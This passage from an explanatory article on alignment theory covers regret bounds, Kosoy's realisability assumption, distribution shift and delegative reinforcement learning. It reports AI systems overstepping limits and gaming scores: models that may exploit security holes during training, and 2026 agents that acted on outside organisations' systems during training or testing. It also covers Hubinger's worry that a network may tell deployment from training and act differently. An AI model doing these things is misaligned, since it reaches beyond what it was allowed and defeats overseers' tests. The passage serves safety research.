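The calculation fails if the network can distinguish deployment from training, which Hubinger considered almost impossible to prevent in a competitive system. For example, text from the internet is enough to reveal the date. Kosoy's proposal assumes that the real environment comes from the same prior as the artificial ones, so the network has nothing to distinguish. Hubinger accepted that the difficulty then becomes this realisability assumption, and seriously questioned whether it could hold in practice. It does seem to be the hardest assumption to justify. An exact Bayesian agent would need it too, but for a deep network somebody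 must also show that training comes close to the optimum.

### Changed conditions

A regret bound for arbitrary sequences holds even if deployment differs from training, but only for a system that keeps learning and receives a loss for its decisions. If developers freeze the weights after training, the guarantee covers later decisions only if new examples come from the same source as the training examples. Christiano has argued that developers can retrain when conditions change, and that the evidence so far is consistent with neural networks achieving low regret in practice. But correction can still come too slowly. If a system makes 1,000 decisions per second and people take a day to notice and correct a fault, it makes about 86 million decisions in the meantime.

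A change can also make the benchmark easier to meet. Suppose one action is right for the first half of a run and another for the second half. The best fixed action is then wrong half the time, so a learner with no regret may also be wrong that often. A useful bound needs comparators that respond to the change.

The change from training to use is particularly large if people use language models trained on human text for work that no human could do. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy said that an AI able to defend against dangerous AI systems would need superhuman abilities to model the world and plan, and that these abilities lie far outside such training data. She considers it "extremely unclear" whether current algorithms would stay aligned when generalising that far. Her programme doesn't focus on deep learning because nobody yet has a good mathematical theory of why it works, though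 she hopes to incorporate one eventually. Further training can also undo earlier safety training, and AISI asks whether theorists can bound how fast a model loses its safety constraints during repeated fine-tuning.

### Harm during training

A guarantee about the finished system doesn't cover harm done while it was learning. A regret bound includes that harm if every training step counts as a round, but it can't prevent early mistakes by an agent that has to learn from them. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning therefore lets the agent hand any step to a human adviser. She assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and at least sometimes takes the best action. In the example with two doors, this means the adviser has to know which one is safe. The agent itself takes only actions it is confident the adviser might take, and it asks for help less and less often. This method gives a regret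 bound even in environments with traps and no second attempts.

Even this proof covers only what the agent does through its intended outputs. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* lists a separate danger, that models may exploit security holes during training to raise their score or influence the outside world. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agents acted on outside organisations' systems during training or testing, and in September OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before training continues. Kosoy has suggested that developers could in principle close off unintended outputs with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it. This is currently far too slow for training large networks.
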